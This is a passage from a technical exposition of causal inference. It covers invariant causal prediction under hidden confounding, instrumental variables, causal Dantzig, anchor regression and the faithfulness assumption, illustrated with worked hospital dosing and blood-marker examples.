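Measuring heart function helps because the data then contain every direct cause of recovery, which is ICP's usual condition. Fitness is still hidden, but its effect on recovery passes through observed features. The set {V, X} remains invariant even if heart function also differs between hospitals.

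The fitness test is a more fragile solution. If the hospitals score it differently, the graph gains an arrow e → T, which makes T a collider on the path e → T ← U → R. Since T also affects recovery through the dose, no invariant set remains.

Holding the blood level fixed does not help, even though it carries the whole effect of the dose. The blood level is downstream of X, so conditioning on it opens the collider at X.

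### Hidden mediators

A hidden variable between an observed feature and the reward is often harmless. Suppose the graph is e → X → H → R with no confounder, where X is the dose and H is the unmeasured drug level in the blood. Holding X fixed blocks the path from e to R, and the remaining variation in H acts as noise in the reward.

*Causal invariance in graphical models with latent variables* (Borriero, Marchetti and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this result. Removing a hidden mediator from the graph makes its observed causes direct causes of the outcome. If there is no hidden confounder, the distribution of the outcome given this enlarged set of direct causes is the same in every environment. The proof assumes that no environment acts on the hidden variables. If patients at one hospital broke the drug down faster, the graph would contain e → H → R, and no invariant set would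 exist.

To test their method, Borriero and colleagues simulated two related outcomes with eight observed features and three hidden variables. One hidden variable was a mediator, one was a common cause of the two outcomes, and the third was a mediator that also affected a feature with no effect on either outcome. They simulated two environments, and in the second they multiplied the noise in the features by random amounts.

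For each candidate set, the procedure regresses the outcomes on the features separately in each of the two environments and tests whether the residuals have the same variances and covariance in both. Several sets usually pass, so it selects the one with the best BIC, a score that improves with fit and worsens with extra features. It found the correct four features in 92% of 50 repetitions.

The test relies on a theorem that an incorrect set will not match the true residual covariance, except when the coefficients lie in a set of measure zero. This is the same kind of argument as the usual defence of faithfulness, and it has the same weakness in finite samples.

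### Weak invariance and instruments

In the dose example, no feature set is invariant, yet much about the system stays the same. The equation R = X + U holds at both hospitals, and U has the same distribution. Borriero and colleagues separate three requirements that ordinary invariance combines:

1. The equation for the outcome is the same in every environment.
2. The distribution of its error term is the same in every environment.
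3. The error term is independent of the observed direct causes.

Weak invariance, which comes from Peters and colleagues, drops the third requirement. The example is only weakly invariant because its error term, U, is correlated with the dose.

Weak invariance implies that there is a fixed causal coefficient, which here is 1. Ordinary regression cannot recover it, because regression always produces a residual that is uncorrelated with X, but the correct residual here is correlated with X. An analyst therefore needs another way to separate the effect of the dose from the effect of fitness.

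An instrumental variable provides one. It affects X, is unrelated to U and affects R only through X. The environment itself can serve as an instrument if it meets these conditions. Suppose the second hospital raised every dose by 2. Average fitness would be the same at both hospitals, so average recovery would differ by 2. Dividing that difference by the change in average dose would give 2/2 = 1.

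In the original example, the environment changes only the variance of the dose, so both hospitals have the same average dose and the same average recovery. The standard instrumental estimate divides the difference in average recovery by the difference in average dose, which here gives 0/0. Two hospitals also provide only one instrument, and each instrument can identify the effect of only one confounded feature, so two hospitals are not enough for two such features.

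Adding an instrument to the regression as an ordinary feature does not restore invariance. Borriero and colleagues prove this with a counterexample in which X depends on an instrument Z, a hidden confounder and its own noise, and the variance of that noise differs between environments. If the dose in our example were Z + U + N, its regression coefficient with Z held fixed would still be 1.5 at one hospital and 1.25 at the other.

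Borriero and colleagues therefore use instruments to correct for the confounding. They added two hidden confounders to their simulation and supplied an instrument for each of the two confounded features. With a sample size of 1,000, the corrected test found the right features in 92% of 50 repetitions, compared with 18% for the test that ignores confounding. The analysis assumed that they knew in advance which effects might be confounded, that the outcome was linear with Gaussian errors, and that no environment shifted the hidden variables. Because there were only 50 repetitions, the corrected test's true success rate for this system could be from about 81% to 98%, and because they all used one set of coefficients, other systems could behave differently.

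They also hid a variable in real data. The data record the abundance of 11 biochemical agents in cells, with and without a reagent that acts on one of them, PKC. With all variables available, the ordinary test accepted Jnk, PKC and Akt as the causes of two other agents, P38 and Erk (p = 0.60). When they removed Jnk, PKC and Akt alone failed the test. They then treated Jnk as a hidden confounder and used four other agents as instruments for PKC, and the pair passed (p = 0.55).

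This result is encouraging but hard to interpret. Borriero and colleagues chose the instruments for how well they predict PKC in a network that biologists broadly accept. But a valid instrument must also be unrelated to the confounder and affect the outcome only through PKC, and predicting PKC well establishes neither condition. The failure of the reduced set might also mean that the reagent changed Jnk itself, which would violate the assumption that hidden variables do not shift.

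### The causal Dantzig

The dose example contains enough information to recover the coefficient without any instrument besides the environment. Compare the average of X² and the average of XR at the two hospitals:

| | First hospital | Second hospital | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| E[X²] | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| E[XR] | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| Regression slope, E[XR]/E[X²] | 1.5 | 1.25 | |

Dividing the change in E[XR] by the change in E[X²] gives 2/2 = 1, the true coefficient. The reason is that

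E[XR] = E[X²] + E[XU].

The last term is the bias that confounding adds to each hospital's slope. It equals 1 at both hospitals, so it cancels when we subtract one slope from the other.

Rothenhäusler, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2017), in *Causal Dantzig*, turn this subtraction into a method for many features. They look for a coefficient vector b such that, for every feature Xₖ, the average

E[Xₖ(R − Xb)]

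is the same in every environment. They call this inner-product invariance. Ordinary regression requires the average to be zero, whereas here it may take any value as long as the value does not change. With two environments and p features, this gives p linear equations in p unknowns.

Their example has the same problem as the dose example and adds two features that are effects of the outcome. A hidden variable affects the outcome, one of these two effects, and X₂, the only feature that directly causes the outcome. The second environment has four times as much independent noise in all three features. With 1,000 observations per environment, the method estimated coefficients of −0.04, 1.00 and 0.03, when the true values were 0, 1 and 0. An instrumental variable analysis would fail, because two environments provide only one instrument for three features and the averages do not differ between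 environments.

The method relies on several assumptions:

- The equations are linear and have the same coefficients in every environment.
- The environments act by adding something to the features that is uncorrelated with the original noise.
- They do not act on the outcome.
- They leave the covariance between the features' noise and the outcome's noise unchanged.

Identifying every coefficient also requires environments that shift every feature at least once. Rothenhäusler and colleagues acknowledge that this is unrealistic with many features. They suggest first selecting features with a sparse regression on the pooled data. The environments then need to shift only the selected features, provided faithfulness holds. The basic method does not need this assumption.

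Suppose the confounder shifts in the dose example, so that the variance of fitness rises from 1 to 2 while the variance of N stays at 1. Then E[X²] rises from 2 to 3 and E[XR] from 3 to 5, and the method returns 2/1 = 2, which is further from the truth than either regression slope. This error can't be detected from the two hospitals' data, because with one feature and two environments some coefficient always satisfies the equation exactly.

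The causal Dantzig also fails if hospitals differ in how strongly doctors adjust the dose to fitness, much as each laboratory's marker in the bandit example reflected the hidden trait with a different strength. Suppose the second hospital uses X = 2 + 2U + N, with U and N both of variance 1. The causal Dantzig then gives 8/7, or about 1.14. The instrumental estimate is still 2/2 = 1, because it requires only that average fitness be the same in both hospitals. If the average dose clearly differs between hospitals, an analyst may therefore prefer the instrumental estimate, even though the causal Dantzig can use more kinds of variation.

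Both methods tolerate measurement error in the features, provided the error has the same distribution in every environment. If each recorded dose included independent error of variance 2, the regression slopes would be 0.75 and 0.83, but the ratio of changes would still be 1 because the error would add the same amount to E[X²] at both hospitals.

### Adding prediction error and sparsity

*Convex Mixed-Integer Programming for Invariant Predictions from Multi-Environment Data* (Zhang, Mazumder and Taeb, 2026) builds a hidden-invariance score from the same principle. For a coefficient vector b, the score is a weighted sum of the squared differences in E[Xₖ(R − Xb)] between each pair of environments. In the dose example, the score is 4(b − 1)², which is zero only at the true coefficient.

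They then choose b to minimise the sum of the prediction error on the pooled data, λ times the score, and a penalty for each feature used. Each feature is either used or not, so the problem mixes whole-number variables with continuous coefficients. Solvers for such problems can rule out large groups of feature sets without examining each one, and can certify how far the best solution found is from the optimum.

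Zhang and colleagues assume a linear system in which environments change only the noise variances of the observed features. The hidden variables, all coefficients and the noise in the outcome must stay the same. They simulated systems that satisfied these assumptions, with two hidden variables and four direct causes among 16 to 18 features. Over 200 trials, their method had a lower average error than the causal Dantzig and found exactly the right features most often. They give no theorem for this version of their method.

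The prediction term improves stability in small samples, but it also introduces a bias that more data cannot remove. In the dose example with equal weight on the two hospitals, and ignoring the penalty for features, the minimum is at

b = 1 + 1/(3 + 4λ).

This gives 1.33 for λ = 0 (the ordinary regression slope on the pooled data), 1.14 for λ = 1 and 1.02 for λ = 10. It approaches the causal coefficient only as λ goes to infinity. The method can still select the right features at moderate values of λ, but its coefficients are a compromise between causal effect and predictive accuracy.

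The causal Dantzig may perform worse in practice because it assumes additive interventions. Zhang and colleagues also compared methods on a computer-controlled light tunnel with a known causal structure. The task was to find the five causes of an infrared reading among 11 variables, using interventions on different parts of the device. Their main methods, which assume no hidden confounding but allow more general interventions, scored higher than the causal Dantzig. Some effects in the tunnel are nonlinear, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the assumption about interventions.

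### Why the causal coefficient may predict badly

Suppose an analyst has found the causal coefficient, 1, and wants to predict recovery from the dose a patient already receives. Predicting R by X leaves an error of U, which has a mean square of 1 at both hospitals. The regression slopes give lower mean squared errors: 0.5 at the first hospital, where the slope is 1.5, and 0.75 at the second, where it is 1.25. They predict better because a high dose is a sign of good fitness, and a prediction based on the causal coefficient doesn't use this information.

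The causal coefficient is the right one for a doctor who sets the dose without regard to fitness, because the dose then carries no information about fitness and one more unit raises recovery by one. Rothenhäusler and colleagues make the same distinction for features measured with error. Regression underestimates the effect of changing such a feature but gives the best linear prediction from its recorded value.

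A bandit agent usually observes its features and does not set them, so a feature's causal effect on the reward is often irrelevant to it too.

The causal coefficient has a different advantage for prediction, which is that its mean squared error is 1 however the hospital chooses doses. The slope of 1.5 has an error of 1 at the second hospital but 2.25 at a hospital where N has variance 8. Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that the causal Dantzig keeps this kind of stability even when the environments do not identify every coefficient. In large samples, the residuals from any solution have the same distribution in all recorded environments. They also keep that distribution in new environments with arbitrarily large additive shifts, if those shifts affect only features that some recorded environment shifted.

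### Anchor regression

If future shifts will be larger than those in the data but not unlimited, the best slope for prediction lies between the regression slope and the causal coefficient. Anchor regression, which Dominik Rothenhäusler and three colleagues published in 2021, is designed for this situation. It works with shifts in averages, so suppose that the two hospitals now differ in their average dose:

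X = s + U + N

R = X + U

where s is 1 at the first hospital and −1 at the second, and U and N have variance 1 at both. If we predict R by bX, the mean squared error at a hospital with shift s is

(2 − b)² + (b − 1)² + (b − 1)²s².

The first two terms are the variance of the error within a hospital. The third is the square of the hospital's average error. Anchor regression minimises the within-hospital variance plus λ times the squared average error across the recorded hospitals. Since s² = 1 at both, the quantity it minimises here is

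(2 − b)² + (b − 1)² + λ(b − 1)².

This is also the mean squared error at a hospital where s² = λ. Because the error grows with s², the resulting slope, b = 1 + 1/(2 + λ), has the lowest worst-case error over all shifts up to √λ in either direction. Setting λ = 1 gives ordinary regression on the pooled data, and letting λ grow without limit gives the instrumental variable estimate.

The table compares three slopes, with λ = 4 chosen to guard against shifts up to twice as large as those in the data.

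| Slope | Error at s = 0 | s = 1 | s = 2 | s = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.33, pooled regression | 0.56 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 3.33 |
| 1.17, anchor regression with λ = 4 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 1.42 |
| 1.00, causal coefficient | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The anchor slope predicts better than the causal coefficient for shifts up to about 3.2 and worse beyond that. Choosing λ therefore requires judging how different future hospitals may be, which cannot be determined from the recorded hospitals.

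Anchor regression can also help when the environment shifts the hidden variable. Suppose hospitals with higher average doses also have fitter patients. The environment is then no longer a valid instrument, and a very large λ no longer leads to the causal coefficient. The method still protects predictions against larger shifts, as long as they change dose and fitness in the same proportion as before.

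Anchor regression protects only against the kind of shift seen across the recorded hospitals. In the original dose example, the hospitals differ only in the variance of the dose, and every slope has an average error of zero at both hospitals, so anchor regression gives the ordinary pooled slope for any λ. It also does not protect against a change in how doctors respond to fitness. At a hospital that gives fitter patients lower doses, with X = −U + N, the anchor slope of 1.17 has a mean squared error of 1.39, which is worse than the causal coefficient's error of 1, even though the average dose has not shifted.

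## A shortcut that passes the invariance test

When no set of features is invariant, an invariance test should reject every set, which warns the analyst that something is wrong. But if the environment affects the reward along two open paths whose effects cancel, the test accepts a set that it should reject, and that set may contain only a shortcut.

### Two differences that cancel

The blood marker from the bandit problem can serve as an example. Suppose that every patient receives treatment 0, and leave out age, so that the equations are

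R = U + noise

X₁ = γU + N

where U is the hidden trait and N is measurement noise from the hospital's laboratory. The marker does not affect recovery. All variables are normal with mean zero, and the noise in R has variance 1 everywhere. In the bandit problem the trait had the same distribution in every hospital. Here two hospitals differ in three ways:

| | Var(U) | γ | Var(N) |
|---|---|---|---|
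| First hospital | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Second hospital | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The graph has the arrows e → U, e → X₁, U → X₁ and U → R. The path e → U → R stays open whether or not we condition on the marker X₁, so no d-invariant set exists.

For a patient with marker value x, the best estimate of U is x multiplied by the slope

γ Var(U) / (γ² Var(U) + Var(N)),

and the variance that remains in U is

Var(U) Var(N) / (γ² Var(U) + Var(N)).

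The next table changes the first hospital into the second in two steps, to show what each difference would do alone.

| What differs from the first hospital | Slope | Remaining variance of U |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Only the trait | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Only the laboratory | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Both | 0.50 | 0.50 |

A more varied trait raises both numbers. The second laboratory's marker responds more strongly to the trait, so a given reading implies a smaller value of U with less uncertainty, which lowers both numbers. The two differences cancel exactly, so among patients with marker value x, recovery is normal with mean x/2 and variance 1.5 at both hospitals.

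The set {X₁} therefore passes any valid invariance test as often as a truly invariant set would. For example, the stricter of the two tests that Peters and colleagues propose fits a regression to all environments but one, predicts the rewards in the remaining one, and checks whether the errors are larger or smaller than the fit implies. This test can detect a change in the coefficients or the residual variance, but neither changes here.

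The empty set fails the test because recovery has variance 2 at the first hospital and 3 at the second. A test that compares variances usually detects this difference with a few hundred patients per hospital. {X₁} is then the only accepted set, and ICP returns the marker as a cause of recovery. At the 5% level, the probability of this error approaches 95% as the sample grows, because the test rejects the empty set more reliably but continues to accept {X₁}.

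The cancellation requires particular combinations of γ, Var(N) and Var(U). The slope and the remaining variance both equal 0.5 at every point on the curve Var(N) = γ, Var(U) = 1/(2 − γ), for γ between 0 and 2. For example, another hospital with γ = 0.5, Var(N) = 0.5 and Var(U) = 2/3 would also fit the pattern. If hospitals' values vary independently over a continuous range, the probability of landing exactly on the curve is zero, and each additional hospital adds two more equations that would have to hold by chance. This is the usual defence of faithfulness, and it is more convincing with ten hospitals than with two. It does not rule out values close to the curve, and it fails if something keeps the values on the curve, such as a controller that holds an outcome steady or a training procedure that searches for features that pass the test.

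### A third hospital

Suppose a third hospital is like the first, except that its laboratory reports the marker on a reversed scale, so γ = −1. The remaining variance of U is again 0.5, but the slope is −0.5.

The harm from this appears when we bring back the second treatment, whose reward is −U plus noise. A policy learned from the first two hospitals gives treatment 0 to patients with a positive marker and treatment 1 to the others. By the formula from the bandit problem, its expected reward is √(2/π) × Cov(U, X₁)/SD(X₁), which is 0.56 at the first hospital, 0.98 at the second and −0.56 at the third. Giving every patient the same treatment would have an expected reward of zero at all three.

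It is tempting to blame this failure on a violation of faithfulness, but that depends on what we count as the full range of environments. Saengkyongam and colleagues use two separate assumptions to get from a passed test to a d-invariant set:

- Faithfulness: if, under some policy that uses only the features in S, the distribution of the reward given S is the same in *all* environments where a policy might be used, then S is d-invariant.
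- Heterogeneity: if this distribution is the same in all *recorded* environments, then it is the same in all environments where a policy might be used.

With records from the first two hospitals only, the same numbers violate one assumption or the other:

| Where a policy might be used | Is {X₁} invariant there? | Faithfulness | Heterogeneity |
|---|---|---|---|
| First two hospitals | yes | violated | holds |
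| All three hospitals | no | holds | violated |

In the first row, {X₁} is statistically invariant in every environment that matters, although it is not invariant according to the graph. In the second row, {X₁} passes the test only because the two recorded hospitals happened to be alike in the one respect that the test examines. The third hospital breaks the invariance, so the second row is not a failure of faithfulness.

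The two violations have different consequences. If the policy is used only at the first two hospitals, the violation of faithfulness doesn't harm patients. A given marker value predicts recovery equally well at both hospitals, and a policy based on the marker achieves the reward that the data suggest. But the causal conclusion is wrong, so a doctor who read ICP's output as advice might try to improve recovery by changing the marker, which would achieve nothing. If the policy might be used at a third hospital, the policy itself may fail there.

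However, faithfulness can matter for decisions even when the data cover every environment. Suppose there are no features, and the trait averages 1 at one hospital and −1 at another, with the same variance. If doctors choose between the two treatments by tossing a coin, half the patients receive U and half receive −U. The reward then has the same distribution at both hospitals, so the empty set passes any test of data collected under this policy. But always giving treatment 0 would yield an average reward of 1 at one hospital and −1 at the other. Saengkyongam and colleagues rule this out by letting faithfulness apply to *some* policy instead of every policy. An analyst who doubts the assumption should test each treatment separately, which would reveal the difference in this example.

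### What more environments can do

If the analyst obtains data from the third hospital, {X₁} fails the test. The empty set fails too, and ICP returns nothing.

Peters and colleagues point out that, with perfect tests, adding an environment can add features to ICP's answer but not remove them. Each new environment may eliminate some of the accepted sets, and an intersection of fewer sets is at least as large. This holds as long as at least one set is invariant in every environment. If a feature drops out when a hospital is added, either the test made an error or no set is invariant in every hospital. In the example, the marker was ICP's whole answer with two hospitals and drops out with three. Adding a hospital is a useful check, although it depends on finding one that breaks the cancellation.

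Varied environments can sometimes make the faithfulness assumption unnecessary. For linear Gaussian systems without hidden variables, Peters and colleagues prove that ICP with perfect tests finds every direct cause if the data include an environment without interventions and, for each feature, an environment that fixes that feature alone at a value other than its usual average. The proof allows any coefficients, including ones that cancel. Their example with a coefficient of −1, in which the empty set passed, falls outside the theorem only because its interventions fixed the two causes at zero, which was already their average. If the experimenter had fixed the second cause at 1, the average reward would have been 1 in that environment and 0 in the others, so the empty set would have failed even with the coefficient at −1.

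With fewer experiments, the guarantee also depends on the coefficients. A single intervention on a direct cause that all the other direct causes affect is enough, but only with probability one, assuming the coefficients are drawn from a continuous distribution. So the less an experimenter intervenes, the more the conclusion relies on the absence of cancellations.

This trade is hard to make when a hidden variable affects the reward. An analyst can't fix an unmeasured trait at a chosen value, and hospitals that differ in one unmeasured respect may well differ in others. The analyst can still look for environments that differ in as many ways as possible, such as hospitals that use different laboratory equipment. Ten hospitals that bought the same machine provide many more patients than one hospital does, but they add little protection against the shortcut.

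### Tests that compare only averages

A shortcut can pass more easily if the test examines only part of the distribution. Let the trait have variance 1 at both hospitals, so that the environment acts only on the marker:

| | γ | Var(N) | Slope | Remaining variance of U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hospital | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| Second hospital | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.75 |

The slopes agree, but the residual variances differ. The empty set is d-invariant here because the marker is a collider. The set {X₁} is not even statistically invariant, but a test that compares only slopes or averages will accept it.

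Such tests are common. Saengkyongam and colleagues run a Kruskal–Wallis test on the residuals, which is largely insensitive to their spread. To detect other differences, they suggest adding a kernel two-sample test, which compares whole distributions, and correcting for the number of tests. Bühlmann suggests that ICP could test only the coefficients in systems where they stay the same across environments but the residual distribution changes. This is sensible if the direct causes behave this way, since a full test would reject them. In the example, though, the marker would pass a test of the coefficients alone.

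The spread is worth testing even for a decision-maker who cares only about average reward, because a difference in spread is the only sign in the relation between marker and reward that the two laboratories measure differently. If they can differ in sensitivity, a third might report on the opposite scale. Given the marker, each treatment has the same average reward at both hospitals, and the larger spread at the second one doesn't change which treatment is better. The difference in spread is also hard to detect. Recovery given the marker has variance 1.5 at the first hospital and 1.75 at the second, and a standard comparison of variances would need about 1,300 patients per hospital to detect this four times out of five.

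A test of means and variances is still incomplete. Peters and colleagues describe a system with one observed cause, R = X + noise, in which the second environment multiplies X by a random factor whose mean square is 1. For example, the factor might be 0 for half the patients and √2 for the other half. The variance of X then stays the same, but its distribution changes shape because half of its values are now zero. The empty set passes a test of means and variances, so ICP misses the cause.

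Here and in the marker example, the empty set passes the invariance test, so the intersection of the accepted sets is empty and ICP returns no false cause. But in the marker example, an agent that looks for the accepted set with the highest reward would choose the marker.

### Which guarantees survive a cancellation

The effect of a falsely accepted set depends on how the analyst uses the list of accepted sets. Taking their intersection is the most robust choice, provided that a d-invariant set exists. Barring test errors, every feature in the intersection then affects the reward, even without faithfulness. The proof by Saengkyongam and colleagues starts from any d-invariant set and removes the features that do not affect the reward. The remaining set is still d-invariant by a 1998 graphical result of Tian, Paz and Pearl, so a valid test should accept it regardless of which other sets pass.

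Bühlmann gives the same guarantee for ICP with hidden confounders, based on an earlier result of Peters and colleagues, but he assumes faithfulness. The assumption is needed when no d-invariant set exists. The proof then has no set to start from, and ICP can avoid a false answer only by rejecting every set. Under faithfulness, it does so with enough data. In the exact cancellation, where faithfulness fails, {X₁} passes the invariance test and ICP returns a feature that does not affect the reward.

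If a d-invariant set exists, a test weakened by a small sample can only make the intersection smaller. If none exists, a small sample can produce a false answer even without an exact cancellation, because the test may be strong enough to reject the empty set but too weak to reject {X₁}.

Without assuming faithfulness, an analyst cannot use the data to find out whether a d-invariant set exists, as Saengkyongam and colleagues note. In the exact cancellation, a set passes the invariance test even though no set is d-invariant. The claim that the intersection does not need faithfulness is therefore true only if a d-invariant set exists, and somebody has to know that from another source, such as the way the hospitals work.

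### Unions and rewards

The intersection of the d-invariant sets is often empty even when everything goes well. Suppose hospitals issue different dosing guidelines, the guideline G determines the dose X, and the dose affects recovery R (e → G → X → R). Both {G} and {X} are d-invariant, but they share no feature.

Mogensen, Thams and Peters (2022), in *Invariant Ancestry Search*, avoid this by taking the union of all minimal invariant sets instead. An invariant set is minimal if none of its proper subsets is invariant. In the guideline example the union is {G, X}, and both features affect recovery. This again follows from the result of Tian, Paz and Pearl. If a d-invariant set contains a feature that does not affect the reward, removing that feature leaves a smaller d-invariant set, so the original set is not minimal.

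A union is less tolerant of false acceptances. To see this, return to the hospitals with the exact cancellation and suppose that the trait affects recovery only through heart function V, which both hospitals record:

V = U + noise

R = V + noise

with both noise variances equal to 1. {V} is now d-invariant, and so is {V, X₁}, because holding V fixed blocks every path from the trait to recovery. {X₁} is not d-invariant but still passes, since R is again U plus noise that has nothing to do with the hospital. The intersection of the three accepted sets is empty, as the proof requires. But {V} and {X₁} are both minimal, so their union includes the marker. One cancellation is enough to spoil the union even though a d-invariant set exists.

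The third rule is to keep the accepted set with the highest estimated reward, which is how Saengkyongam and colleagues choose a policy. This works despite the cancellation when heart function is on record. The reward is 1.13 at the first hospital and 1.38 at the second for a policy based on V, compared with 0.56 and 0.98 for one based on the marker. Adding the marker to V doesn't increase the reward.

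The marker cannot cancel exactly in this way when the variables are normal and the trait varies equally at every hospital, because Var(U) = 1/(2 − γ) then allows only one value of γ. Other distributions allow exact cancellation. Suppose the trait is 1 for half the patients and −1 for the other half at every hospital, and the laboratory reports the marker as high, low or unclear, with high meaning a trait of 1. At both hospitals, 90% of clear readings are correct. The hospitals differ only in the share of readings that are unclear, which is 20% at the first and 50% at the second, regardless of the trait.

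{X₁} is not d-invariant, because the marker is again a collider. Yet at both hospitals, the trait has a 90% chance of being 1 given a high reading and a 50% chance given an unclear one, so {X₁} passes every test. This result doesn't require finely tuned numbers, because any two rates of unclear readings would produce it.

The empty set is d-invariant here, and a policy based on it earns zero at every hospital. A policy that follows clear readings earns 0.64 at the first hospital and 0.40 at the second, so the algorithm selects it. At a third hospital that reverses the labels on its clear readings and leaves 20% of readings unclear, the policy earns −0.64. An optimal d-invariant policy would never do worse than the best constant treatment, but the algorithm no longer returns such a policy.

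The table gives the result of each rule in the three examples when the records cover the first two hospitals and the tests are perfect.

| | Exact cancellation, V not recorded | Exact cancellation, V recorded | Unclear readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| d-invariant sets | none | {V}, {V, X₁} | the empty set |
| Accepted sets | {X₁} | {V}, {X₁}, {V, X₁} | the empty set, {X₁} |
| Intersection | X₁ | nothing | nothing |
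| Union of minimal sets | X₁ | V and X₁ | nothing |
| Highest reward | X₁ | V | X₁ |

The intersection requires only one accepted set to be right, while the union requires every minimal set to be. Selecting a set by its reward can still work if the false sets predict poorly, but shortcuts predict well in the training environments. A policy that uses a marker of a hidden cause of the reward will often earn more there than one that uses the features that remain reliable, so a single false acceptance can determine which policy is chosen.

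Testing all the accepted features together provides a partial check. Saengkyongam and colleagues prove that if some d-invariant set exists and every hidden variable directly affects the reward, then one d-invariant set contains all the others. Under faithfulness, the combined set of accepted features should then also pass the test. If it fails, at least one of these assumptions is wrong. However, the check would not detect a problem in any of the three examples, because the combined set passes in each.

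## How common near-cancellations are

The hospital examples use numbers chosen to make the paths cancel. To judge how often paths would cancel by accident, statisticians study linear models with randomly drawn coefficients. Exact cancellations almost never occur in these models, but near-cancellations are common.

### Why exact cancellations have probability zero

Suppose X₁ affects X₂, and both affect X₃:

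X₁ = noise

X₂ = aX₁ + noise

X₃ = bX₁ + cX₂ + noise

Each noise term has variance 1. The covariance between X₁ and X₃ is b + ac, the sum of the direct effect and the effect through X₂, so the two variables are independent only if b = −ac. Once we have drawn a and c, only one value of b produces the cancellation, and a continuous distribution gives any single value probability zero.

The same reasoning covers larger linear models with Gaussian noise. Every independence corresponds to a polynomial equation in the coefficients, and if the graph doesn't imply the independence, the solutions form a surface with no volume. Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines used this in 1993 to prove that unfaithful coefficients have probability zero. Meek proved the equivalent result for discrete variables in *Strong completeness and faithfulness in Bayesian networks* (1995).

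### What a finite sample needs

If b + ac is 0.001 instead of zero, faithfulness holds, but no realistic test will detect the difference. Detecting a correlation of size ρ four times out of five at the 5% level takes about 8/ρ² observations. That means 800 observations for a correlation of 0.1, 80,000 for 0.01 and 8 million for 0.001.

Zhang and Spirtes (2003), in *Strong Faithfulness and Uniform Consistency in Causal Inference*, describe the problem using two kinds of consistency. A method is pointwise consistent if its probability of error goes to zero as the sample grows, whatever the true distribution. The sample size it needs may depend on that distribution, which the analyst doesn't know. A method is uniformly consistent if one sample size keeps the probability of error small for every distribution the assumptions allow.

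Pointwise consistent methods for inferring causal effects exist under the Markov condition and faithfulness. But Robins, Scheines, Spirtes and Wasserman proved that no informative method is uniformly consistent if the time order of the variables is unknown or there may be hidden confounders. For any distribution in which an effect has one value, there is another arbitrarily close to it in which the effect is clearly different. Both can be faithful, so faithfulness doesn't help choose between them.

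Zhang and Spirtes therefore propose strong faithfulness. A Gaussian distribution is λ-strong-faithful if every partial correlation that the graph does not force to be zero is larger than λ in absolute value. A partial correlation is the correlation that remains between two variables when others are held fixed. They prove that under this condition, for any fixed λ above zero, a series of ordinary correlation tests can identify the graph with uniform consistency, up to graphs that imply the same independences. The proof assumes there are no hidden confounders.

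The price is that violations no longer have probability zero.

### The volume of near-violations

*Geometry of the Faithfulness Assumption in Causal Inference* (Uhler, Raskutti and colleagues, 2013) measures how large the set of violations is. In the three-variable model, each choice of (a, b, c) is a point in a cube with sides from −1 to 1. Each of the three pairs of variables can be independent with the third variable held fixed or not, which gives six possible independences. Three of them require one coefficient to be zero, so they form flat planes through the cube. The other three are cancellations and form curved surfaces, such as b = −ac.

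Strong faithfulness excludes a layer around each surface as well as the surface itself. For given a and c, the covariance b + ac is within λ of zero when b lies in an interval of length 2λ. Since b ranges over a length of 2, this layer takes up about a fraction λ of the cube. The layer that strong faithfulness excludes is somewhat thicker, because it is defined by correlations, which are no larger in magnitude than the covariances when the variables have variances of at least 1.

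The layer around one surface is small, but the number of surfaces grows quickly with the number of variables. Ten variables form 45 pairs, and each pair has 256 possible sets of other variables to hold fixed, so there are up to 11,520 surfaces. Denser graphs have more of these surfaces because the graph itself implies fewer independences. Their surfaces are also more curved, so the layer around each can fill more of the space.

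The simplest case to calculate is a tree, in which every variable except the first has exactly one direct cause. Take an arrow from Xᵢ to Xⱼ with coefficient a. If we hold the direct cause of Xᵢ fixed, only the noise in Xᵢ varies, and the correlation between Xᵢ and Xⱼ is

a/√(1 + a²).

This is smaller than a in absolute value, so any coefficient between −λ and λ violates strong faithfulness. A coefficient drawn uniformly between −1 and 1 avoids that range with probability 1 − λ. A tree with p variables has p − 1 arrows, so the probability of at least one violation is at least

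1 − (1 − λ)^(p−1).

For λ = 0.01 this is 9% with ten variables and 63% with 100.

Uhler and colleagues derive similar lower bounds for graphs with more paths, and they simulate 10,000 random graphs at each of several densities. The table gives the share of coefficient choices that violate strong faithfulness in graphs with ten variables. The first three rows come from their formulas, and the last comes from their simulations of sparse graphs, in which a variable has on average two direct causes or effects.

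| Graph with ten variables | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.01 | λ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree | at least 61% | at least 9% | at least 1% |
| Single ring of arrows | at least 99% | at least 37% | at least 4% |
| One variable affects eight others, which all affect the tenth | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | at least 64% |
| Random sparse graphs, simulated | nearly 100% | about 90% | about 70% |

Even with 80,000 observations, then, most of these random sparse models contain some dependence that a test could easily miss.

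### How much the random models prove

These percentages depend on how the coefficients are drawn. All the surfaces pass through the point where every coefficient is zero, so a distribution that favours small coefficients produces more violations, and one that favours values near −1 and 1 produces fewer. Uhler and colleagues also gave every noise term the same variance.

The percentages also include violations caused by weak effects as well as those caused by cancellations. A tree has only one path between any two variables, so nothing can cancel, and its violations all come from weak effects. Missing a weak effect often does little harm. To separate the two causes, Uhler and colleagues repeated the simulations with every coefficient at least 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 in absolute value. Violations became much rarer in trees and somewhat rarer in rings. Their frequency hardly changed in the graph with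 eight parallel paths, because strong effects can cancel as easily as weak ones.

Boeken, Forré and Mooij (2024), in *Are Bayesian networks typically faithful?*, defend faithfulness without choosing a distribution for the coefficients. They prove that, among all distributions that satisfy the Markov condition for a given graph, the faithful ones form an open and dense set. This means that a faithful distribution stays faithful after any small enough change (open), and that every unfaithful distribution has faithful ones arbitrarily close to it (dense). The result doesn't require linear equations or Gaussian noise, and versions of it cover graphs with hidden variables, as long as we require faithfulness only among the observed variables.

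This strengthens the argument against exact cancellations but not the argument against near-cancellations. A finite sample cannot recognise a faithful distribution that lies arbitrarily close to an unfaithful one. An open and dense set can also have a small volume. If we list all the fractions between 0 and 1 and put a tiny open interval around each, the intervals together form an open and dense set, yet their total length can be as small as we like. Boeken and colleagues show that standard causal discovery algorithms are consistent on an open and dense set of models, but only pointwise, with no single sample size that works for all of them.

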